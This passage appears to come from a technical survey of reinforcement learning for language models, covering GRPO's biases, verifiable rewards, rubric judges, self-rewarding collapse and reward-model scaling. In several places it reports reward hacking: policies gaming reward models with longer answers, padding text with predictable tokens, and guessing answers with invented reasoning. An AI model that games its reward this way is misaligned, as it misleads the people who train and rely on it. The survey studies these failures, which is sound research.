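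Dividing by the standard deviation creates a difficulty bias. *What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates it with a group of eight answers, of which seven are on one side and one is on the other. With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, these are the sums of the advantages, ignoring their signs:

| Group | Without the division | With the division |
|---|---|---|
| Four right, four wrong | 4.0 | 8.0 |
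| Seven right, one wrong | 1.75 | 5.3 |

The lopsided group's total rises from 44% to 66% of the even group's, so the even group still has more influence by this measure. *What Broke & Why*, however, describes GRPO as giving the most weight to prompts that are almost decided. The single wrong answer in the lopsided group does have the largest advantage in magnitude, at −2.65.

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) cites a result that, for large groups and ignoring clipping, GRPO maximises $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$ instead of the success rate $p$. Raising the success rate from 98% to 99% then counts about four times as much as raising it from 50% to 51%.

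When all the answers in a group are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the rollouts. At a success rate of 90%, this happens to 43% of groups of eight. DAPO filters these groups out, but *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) points out that the remaining groups give a biased estimate of the policy's success rate. If the policy solves a problem 10% of the time, groups of eight with both right and wrong answers contain 17.6% right answers on average, so the problem looks easier than it is. Dividing by the standard deviation rescales this error but does not remove it.

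Without a critic, the policy no longer depends on a second network whose estimates must stay accurate as the policy changes. Each update instead depends on which responses are grouped together, how many are in the group and how much their rewards differ.

### Replacing the reward model with a check

*DeepSeekMath*, which introduced GRPO, used a learned reward model in its experiments, although GRPO is often associated with rule-based rewards. Some runs also retrained the reward model on the policy's new answers. Removing the reward model is a separate step from removing the critic.

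A verifiable reward comes from a program. For a mathematics problem, the program extracts the final answer and compares it with the known one. For code, it runs unit tests. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek trained a reasoning model, R1-Zero, with RL straight from a base model, using an accuracy reward and an equally weighted format reward for putting the reasoning inside designated tags. DeepSeek used no learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found them open to exploitation during large-scale RL.

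Replacing the reward model with a check such as a unit test removes one source of drift, because the test gives the same program the same result at step 10 and at step 10,000. Liu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is then no longer necessary, since one of its main purposes was to keep answers where the reward model was accurate. Dropping the reference model too leaves only the policy, so a 7-billion-parameter run needs 112 GB of memory before activations. Liu and colleagues trained a model of that size in 27 hours on eight A100s. But verifiable rewards don't prevent all instability, since the runs that collapsed because of mismatched engines also used them.

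The policy also has to solve a problem occasionally before RL can help with it. If it succeeds once in 1,000 attempts, only about 6% of groups of 64 contain a right answer, and the other groups have no effect on training.

Large gains from this kind of RL can be misleading. Liu and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B averaged 33.1% on five mathematics tests when given only the question, but 7.9% when they wrapped the question in the prompt template used for R1-Zero. RL with a suitable set of questions raised the average to about 40%. That is a gain of about 32 points over the score with the template but about 7 over the score without it, so much of the apparent improvement only restored an ability that the template had suppressed.

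A checker that tests only the final answer can also reward a guess followed by invented reasoning, as Wang and colleagues explain, because it doesn't test how the policy reached the answer. On a question with four options, random guessing earns full reward a quarter of the time.

The larger limitation is that most of what people want from an assistant has no known answer. A program can check that a letter of condolence has fewer than 200 words and includes the right name, but not whether it is kind, well written or shows good judgement in its advice. DeepSeek brought learned rewards back for this reason. According to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), DeepSeek first trained the full R1 model on reasoning tasks using RL with rule-based rewards. A later RL stage covered all kinds of prompt and added learned preference rewards for helpfulness and safety.

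Where verifiable rewards apply, the score depends on the quality of the checker and on a supply of problems that the policy solves only some of the time, rather than on how closely the policy's answers resemble old comparisons.

### Rubrics and judge models

Rubrics extend part of this approach to open-ended tasks. A rubric is a list of weighted criteria. For the letter of condolence, the criteria might be that the letter includes a specific memory of the person who died, offers practical help and gives no advice about how to grieve. A judge model, usually a general language model, scores the response against the rubric. The judge still makes mistakes, but people can read the criteria and change them without collecting new comparisons.

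A fixed rubric stops being useful once the policy satisfies it. If all eight letters in a group meet every criterion, they get the same score and GRPO gets no training signal from them, even if one letter is much better than the rest. In *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric*, Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happened in a system that alternated between fixed periods of training the policy and training a rubric writer. The share of groups with identical scores was 27–32% up to step 800 and reached 44% at step 1,000.

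Their method, RACE, updates the rubrics when the scores stop separating the responses. One 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model both answers prompts and writes rubrics, and a frozen 1.7-billion-parameter model judges the answers. RACE sorts each group of responses by how much their scores and their texts vary:

| Scores | Texts | What RACE does |
|---|---|---|
| Spread out | Any | Trains the policy on the group |
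| Nearly equal | Nearly the same | Ignores the group |
| Nearly equal | Different | Saves the group for rubric training |

When too many groups have high, nearly equal scores, RACE pauses policy training and trains the rubric writer. It takes the highest- and lowest-scoring responses from each saved group and rewards new rubrics that widen the gap between their scores. It returns to policy training when the rubrics stop improving.

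After 500 policy updates, these were the average scores on eight benchmarks:

| Source of the reward | Average |
|---|---|
| Conventional reward model | 63.5 |
| Rubrics from an untrained Qwen3-8B | 70.1 |
| Rubrics from GPT-4.1 | 71.0 |
| Rubrics trained on a fixed schedule (EvoLM) | 71.3 |
| RACE | 73.0 |

RACE beat the fixed schedule on all eight benchmarks. Late in training, the share of groups whose responses all had identical scores was 22–25%, with no lasting rise. Training the policy on every group, including those with nearly equal scores, cut the average to 70.8. One would expect this drop if GRPO amplifies noise in such groups. A version with a simple filter and no other routing scored 70.9, so filtering alone wasn't enough.

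The rubric reward treats the old rubric's ordering as correct, even when it is wrong. Suppose the old rubric gave two letters 0.82 and 0.80, but the second letter was really better. A new rubric that correctly reversed the order would get a negative reward, while one that widened the gap would get a positive reward. If the old scores were equal, a fixed rule determines which letter counts as better. RACE therefore trains rubrics to produce wider score gaps without independent evidence that they rank the letters correctly.

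Separate tests on labelled comparisons suggest that the rubrics became somewhat more accurate. On JudgeBench, the small judge scored 35.0 with RACE's rubrics and 32.2 with those from the fixed schedule. Using GPT-5.4 as the judge raised RACE's score to 62.2, so the judge mattered far more than the rubric method. Chen and colleagues trained only one policy with one judge, and their eight benchmarks covered mathematics, code, reasoning and knowledge, mostly with definite right answers. The gains may not carry over to open-ended writing, where rubrics are most needed.

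Rubrics remove the need to retrain a reward model on comparisons, but the reward then depends on the judge's ability and on criteria that separate good answers from acceptable ones. If the policy also writes the rubrics, as in RACE, the policy and the reward are coupled again.

### Labels from another model

RACE needed prompts but no human preference labels, because the judge supplied every verdict. Training on such verdicts is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The best-known early version is Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model criticised and revised its own answers according to a list of principles, and Anthropic fine-tuned it on the revisions. The model then used the principles to compare pairs of answers, and its choices became the harmlessness labels for training a reward model. People still wrote the principles and supplied the helpfulness labels.

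AI feedback largely solves the problem of stale labels, because a judge model can compare the current policy's answers at every step. The judge's labels may still be wrong, and their errors may be more uniform than those in human labels. Wang and colleagues note that the policy maximises one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and its preferences in language. Collecting more labels from the same judge averages out its random errors but not a consistent preference for, say, a confident tone.

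### When a model rewards itself

Self-rewarding training also removes the outside judge. TTRL generates several answers to a problem and treats the most common one as correct. Intuitor and RENT reward text in which the model was confident about each token, without comparing answers.

Majority voting reinforces the policy's most common answer, even when it is wrong. If seven of 12 responses give the answer 36 and five give the correct answer, 42, training makes 36 more likely. *Co-RL* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified case with one right answer and one wrong one. In that case, the policy's chance of being right moves towards 100% if it starts above 50% and towards zero if it starts below.

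In experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, training collapsed with TTRL, Intuitor and RENT. TTRL's majority answers became less accurate as training went on, and the model's performance dropped sharply late in the run. With Intuitor and RENT, responses became excessively long while the differences in reward shrank. Both methods average confidence over tokens, so padding an answer with predictable text could raise the reward, which may explain the length.

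Co-RL trains two models at once and rewards each for matching the other's majority answer. In the simplified theory, both models end up right if their starting chances add up to more than 100%, and both end up wrong if the sum is lower:

| Model A's chance | Model B's chance | Each rewards itself | Each rewards the other |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | A right, B wrong | Both right |
| 60% | 30% | A right, B wrong | Both wrong |

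The second row shows that a peer can also make a model fail when it would have succeeded alone. If the two chances were independent and evenly spread between 0 and 100%, both schemes would reach the same average accuracy. Co-RL does better when the models are good at different problems and each is usually right on the problems it is good at. Real problems have many possible wrong answers, so a majority vote can be correct even when fewer than half the responses are.

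The experiments were more favourable than the second row might suggest. Yang and colleagues trained pairs of models from different families on mathematics problems without answers, and gave one model in each pair rephrased questions. These are average scores on seven tests of mathematics, code and science:

| Model | Before RL | Own majority (TTRL) | Other model's majority (Co-RL+) | True answers |
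|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 42.1 | 47.3 | 49.3 | 47.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 38.7 | 43.1 | 43.9 | 43.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 50.4 | 54.9 | 58.3 | 57.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44.7 | 46.1 | 47.7 | 47.1 |

Co-RL's small average lead over training on true answers doesn't show that a peer's vote is a better signal than the true answer, because the average includes code and science, which none of the methods trained on. On MATH-500, a mathematics test, Qwen2.5-7B scored 76.8% with true answers and 76.4% with Co-RL.

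Co-RL's stronger result is its stability. At the end of long runs with the two larger models, it was about 22 points ahead of TTRL on MATH-500. Its lead on the same test was only 2 points in the benchmark results for Qwen2.5-7B, so most of the larger gap probably comes from TTRL's collapse late in training.

Co-RL seems to work because the models differ. At the end of training, two copies from the same family agreed on 79.8% of majority answers, while models from different families agreed on 68.4%. Adding rephrased questions lowered agreement to 60.4%. Across 12 runs, lower agreement was correlated with larger gains over TTRL. One model can correct the other on problems that exactly one of them gets right. Before training, these made up 29–31% of problems for pairs from different families and 19–25% for pairs from the same family. When both models favour the same wrong answer, Co-RL reinforces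 it just as self-rewarding does.

In Co-RL, each model's reward no longer depends on its own answers, but it depends on a peer that makes different mistakes. The method also needs answers that a program can match, such as the solution to an equation, so the two models can't vote on a letter of condolence. Training two 7-billion-parameter policies takes 224 GB of memory, compared with 112 GB for one, not counting reference models. To account for the extra computation, Yang and colleagues also trained both models in each pair separately with TTRL, and Co-RL still did better.

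## Do larger reward models, more labels and more compute help?

Instead of removing parts of RLHF, developers can keep them all and make them bigger. Pretraining improves predictably with larger models, more text and more computation. Hou, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Does RLHF Scale?*, ran what seems to be the first systematic test of whether RLHF does too. They trained more than 20 models, with about 9 billion, 32 billion or 200 billion parameters, and varied each part of the process:

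| What changed | Range | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Responses per prompt | 1 to 16 | Most of the gain came by 4 |
| Reward model | 9 billion or 32 billion parameters | The larger one was better for reasoning, worse for general preferences |
| Prompts for RL | Up to more than 200,000 | Fast early gains, then very little, while the reward kept rising |
| Policy, with a 32-billion-parameter reward model | 9 billion to 200 billion parameters | The gain from RL fell from 4.4 to 1.9 points |
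| Algorithm | PPO or GRPO | Similar scores |

Before RL, the 9-billion-parameter policy averaged 50.7 on five tests of mathematics, science, coding and general knowledge. These were its averages after PPO:

| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion parameters | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion parameters | 53.5 | 53.6 |

With the larger reward model, going from 4 to 16 responses added only 0.1 points, although the policy had to generate four times as much text.

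Hou and colleagues suspect that the reward model is at fault because its mistakes add noise to training, but they say the RL algorithms may also be partly at fault. Their comparison with best-of-n sampling suggests that they are. Picking the response the reward model scored highest from several improved results much more than training on the same number of responses. The policy therefore failed to learn some of the improvement that the reward model's scores already made possible.

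Most of these results concern reasoning, where the reward model learned from answers marked right or wrong. On AlignBench, a test closer to ordinary RLHF, policies did better with the smaller reward model, and using 16 responses per prompt lowered the score. Hou and colleagues think the larger reward model may have fitted noise in the preference labels.

The shrinking gain for larger policies is worrying but hard to interpret, because a larger policy starts with higher scores and has fewer easy improvements left. Gao and colleagues also found that their larger policy started with a higher score and improved less.

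In tests on mathematics, the reward model got steadily better at picking correct solutions as it was trained on more problems, and new problems helped more than extra solutions to old ones. But these labels recorded only whether a solution was correct. Human preferences are noisier, and under the joint law for labels and KL divergence, policy gains grow only with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Google DeepMind reduced the number of labels it needed more than tenfold by using fresh responses and better-chosen pairs.

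### A reward model nine times the size of the policy

Wang, Lee and colleagues at NVIDIA reported a clearer benefit from larger reward models in *Nemotron-Cascade* (December 2025). They trained models with 8 billion and 14 billion parameters in a series of RL stages, starting with RLHF. They used GRPO and made only one update from each batch, so they never reused old responses.

Researchers trained reward models with 7 billion to 72 billion parameters on 82,000 preference pairs. Starting from a 72-billion-parameter model that had already learned from 15 million pairs gave no lasting advantage. The resulting model scored 94.1 on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers, while the 72-billion-parameter model without the earlier training scored 95.2.

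Wang and colleagues then trained the same 7-billion-parameter policy with each reward model. The largest gave the policy its best style-adjusted score on ArenaHard, where a language model judges answers to difficult requests. With the 7-billion-parameter reward model, the policy raised its reward by writing longer answers, and adjusting for style substantially lowered its ArenaHard score. With the 72-billion-parameter model, length stayed much steadier, and accuracy on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition was about three points higher. These results conflict with the AlignBench result, perhaps because the preference data differed.

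Runs with the smallest reward model also collapsed early. All the runs below had a weak KL penalty, with a weight of 0.001, and the table shows the best checkpoint before each collapse:

| Loss and reward | Step | ArenaHard | ArenaHard, adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token-level loss | 350 | 46.6 | 43.1 |
| Sequence-level loss | 550 | 48.7 | 46.6 |
| Sequence-level loss and reward shaping | 950 | 50.8 | 45.8 |

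A token-level loss gives every token in a batch the same weight. If a batch has one response of 100 tokens and another of 900, the longer one gets 90% of the weight. A sequence-level loss first averages over the tokens in each response, so each response gets half.

Dividing each answer's loss by its length probably helps when a reward model overrates long answers, because those answers no longer dominate the update. In the mathematics runs with GRPO, however, it made answers grow, because it weakened the penalty on long wrong ones. Whether dividing by length is safer therefore seems to depend on which mistakes the reward encourages.

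Reward shaping limits the influence of extreme scores. It normalises the rewards within each group, as GRPO does, and then applies tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1. In a group of eight, one response can be at most 2.65 standard deviations above the average, and tanh reduces this to 0.99. A response 0.3 standard deviations above the average drops only to 0.29.

Wang and colleagues say that adding a KL penalty also helps when runs collapse early, but every run in the table had one, so we can't check this claim there. Reward shaping delayed collapse and raised the ordinary ArenaHard score by 2.1 points, but part of that gain probably came from style, because the style-adjusted score fell by 0.8 points. Accuracy on AIME 2025 also fell by 2 points.

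With the 72-billion-parameter reward model and an 8-billion-parameter policy, training was stable without any of these techniques:

| Measure | KL penalty, sequence-level loss and shaping | None of these |
|---|---|---|
| Best step | 500 | 600 |
| ArenaHard | 90.0 | 91.0 |
| ArenaHard, adjusted for style | 89.1 | 89.4 |
| Coding (LiveCodeBench v6) | 65.7 | 65.9 |
| Mathematics (AIME 2025) | 73.8 | 75.0 |

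These results come from a different policy than the one in the runs that collapsed, so they don't isolate the effect of the reward model. The tests that used the same policy with every reward model are better evidence that larger reward models helped.

This stability came from a reward model nine times the size of the policy. By the earlier byte count, the frozen reward model takes 144 GB of memory, more than the 128 GB needed to train the policy. InstructGPT's largest policy was 29 times the size of its reward model. The experiments don't show whether stability depends on the reward model's absolute size or its size relative to the policy. If relative size matters, a 175-billion-parameter policy would need a reward model with about 1.6 trillion parameters, and a developer could never use this method to train its largest model.

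Wang and colleagues reused prompts from the preference data because prompts unlike those in the reward model's training data often caused instability or collapse. They left out mathematics problems because including them had lowered accuracy on AIME 2025 by 2% in early runs.

RLHF raised ArenaHard scores by 16 to 20 points but lowered scores on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey exact instructions, by 14 to 21 points. (For the 14-billion-parameter model, the paper reports a gain of 19.2 and a drop of 12.4, but the scores it lists differ by 16.2 and 13.6.) One reason for the drop is that the reward model gave higher scores to qualities that can conflict with exact instructions. A later RL stage, in which a program checked whether answers followed the instructions, raised IFEval scores above their level before RLHF. The finished models scored 82 to 90 on IFEval, and their ArenaHard scores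 were 2 to 4 points lower than just after RLHF.

RewardBench scores only roughly predicted which reward model would produce a good policy. Low-scoring reward models usually produced poor policies, but the highest-scoring one didn't always produce the best. The 7-billion-parameter reward model that the policy exploited with longer answers scored 92.0, only about three points below the largest reward model.

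### Accuracy is not enough

A benchmark like RewardBench checks which response gets the higher score, but not by how much. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of the gap matters. When a reward model gives nearly equal scores to the current policy's responses to a prompt (low reward variance), the policy gradient is weak, even if the ranking is perfect.

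In this invented example, the policy gives three responses equal probability:

| Response | True quality | Reward model 1 | Reward model 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.51 | 1.0 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.52 | 0.8 |

Reward model 1 ranks every pair correctly, while reward model 2 wrongly ranks B above C. But if each response has its own adjustable logit, the exact policy gradient at first raises average quality 40 times as fast with reward model 2 as with reward model 1. Reward model 1 does better later because it slowly leads the policy to C, while reward model 2 leads it to B.

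The main theorem gives a minimum time for training to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount. This minimum is proportional to the reward variance to the power of −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it 10 times longer. The result covers both the proxy reward and the true reward, for any policy that generates text token by token in the usual way. The proof shows that low variance makes the gradient small and keeps it from growing quickly.

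Two further theorems assume a separate logit for each response, as in the example. The first shows that training can be arbitrarily slow with a perfectly accurate reward model, and fast with one that ranks almost every pair wrongly but scores one good response far above the rest. The second shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a reward model may clearly separate the responses that one policy often produces but give nearly equal scores to everything that another is likely to produce.

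Dividing by the standard deviation, as GRPO does, can make the updates larger again, but it also amplifies noise in the scores. Hou and colleagues normalised rewards this way, which may have made small errors in their reward models more harmful.

To test the theory, Razin and colleagues trained Pythia-2.8B with RLOO, using a strong reward model as the gold standard. They trained five proxies on different mixtures of pairs from an existing dataset and pairs that the policy had written. They also created a reward that kept the gold ranking but squeezed the scores together. All the rewards had the same overall scale:

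| Reward | Variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on the dataset's responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proxy trained on the policy's pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| Proxy trained on the dataset's pairs | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Gold ranking, squeezed scores | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The gold score rose much more slowly with the squeezed reward than with less accurate proxies. For the first couple of passes over the prompts, training with a proxy worked better than training with the gold reward. Accuracy mattered more later, because the gold score levelled off sooner with the proxies and could fall.

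After one pass, the gain in gold score correlated at 0.83 with reward variance and at 0.94 with a combination of variance and accuracy. It correlated negatively with accuracy alone, but the comparison covered only a handful of rewards, including one designed to be accurate and slow.

The experiment also supports collecting fresh labels. Training the reward model on pairs of the policy's own responses doubled the reward variance and improved accuracy on those responses, but lowered accuracy on the dataset's responses. Anyone choosing between the proxies with a benchmark of fixed responses would therefore have chosen the wrong one.

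In tests with four public reward models and several small policies, the best reward model varied from one policy to another, which supported the theorem about different policies. One reward model had the highest variance for every policy, and its own score rose the most, but it was too inaccurate for the gold score to rise as much.

### Predicting the gain from more compute

A large run is a smaller gamble if its early results predict the later ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on this question. They trained mainly on mathematics problems with checkable answers and measured the success rate $R$ on held-out problems after $C$ GPU-hours. The results followed a saturating curve:

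$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A-R_0}{1+(C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}.$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting success rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half the total gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. With $B = 2$, a run has made 80% of its total gain at twice $C_{\text{mid}}$, 94% at four times and 98.5% at eight times. For an 8-billion-parameter model, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the next 50,000.

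The curve helps to distinguish changes that raise the ceiling from those that only speed up progress towards it. Larger batches and longer answers slowed early progress but raised the ceiling, so a short test would have favoured the wrong setting. Different ways of normalising advantages had little effect on the ceiling. Computing the final layer at 32 bits, which reduces the mismatch between the generation and training engines, raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61 in the initial recipe. It made little difference to this model in the final recipe, which handled the mismatch better in other ways.

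These results complicate two of Hou and colleagues' conclusions. A much larger mixture-of-experts model had a higher ceiling than the 8-billion-parameter one and overtook it with one-sixth of the RL compute. Hou and colleagues measured each model's gain over its starting score instead of its ceiling, so both findings can be true. Khatri and colleagues also found that varying the number of responses per prompt from 8 to 32 hardly changed the curve at a fixed total batch size. Hou and colleagues let the batch grow with the number of responses, which may explain part of their gain.

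Predictions are less reliable outside the training domain. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) fitted curves to the first 200 steps of two runs with a 14-billion-parameter model, then continued the runs to step 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much compute. The curves predicted the later results well for mathematics but less well for coding and planning.

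They also fitted a curve with no ceiling, in which performance rises with the logarithm of compute. Both curves fitted the first 200 steps almost perfectly. After that, one run stayed closer to the curve with no ceiling, while the other levelled off. Early results may therefore not show how close a run is to its limit.

More compute per problem can also make training steadier. Chen, Gao and Wu (2026), in *CoScale-RL*, derive an approximate formula for the progress made per response,

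$$\mu_p\,\frac{\eta}{N} - \mu_n\left(\frac{\eta}{N}\right)^2,$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $N$ is the number of responses per problem, and $\mu_p$ and $\mu_n$ don't depend on either. If $\eta/N$ is too large, the second term wins and training makes the policy worse. Generating more responses therefore has a similar effect to lowering the learning rate, which prevented collapse in the mismatch experiments. The cost can be prohibitive, since they estimate that a policy that solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts may need at least 10,000 responses for a stable gradient.

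Their method also collects more worked solutions for supervised fine-tuning. Across four mathematics tests, it raised the accuracy of a 0.5-billion-parameter model to an average of 3.76 times its starting level. The recipe from Khatri and colleagues did much worse on the same tests, but it didn't use the extra worked solutions. Chen and colleagues say instability remains unsolved, especially for weak models and very hard problems.

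All these studies used verifiable rewards, so a higher success rate on held-out problems means the policy has improved. In RLHF, a saturating curve might predict the reward model's score accurately while quality declines. In the experiments by Gao and colleagues, the gold reward rose and then fell, a pattern that a saturating curve can't fit. A saturating curve fitted before the peak would predict a plateau where quality drops.

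### Can people still judge the answers?

Scaling RLHF also depends on whether people can tell which answer is better. A person can compare two short summaries in a few minutes, but comparing two long proofs or large programs might take days and require rare expertise.

Suppose labellers pick the better answer 75% of the time. If their accuracy falls to 55% on harder tasks, they need about 33 times as many independent labels to identify the better answer with the same confidence. If it falls to 45% because the worse answer looks more convincing, extra labels strengthen the wrong conclusion, and a larger reward model would predict the labellers' mistakes more accurately.

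Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work on learning from human comparisons, told BetaKit in an article published in October 2026 that RLHF is "extremely difficult to scale" and "will probably break down at some point". The article gives no technical argument for this, but it reports his prediction that large parts of AI development will soon be extremely hard for people to follow. People would then have to rely on AI systems to measure and review other AI systems, which brings further risks. Christiano said that researchers are pursuing several alternatives, but that it is unclear which will work or when.
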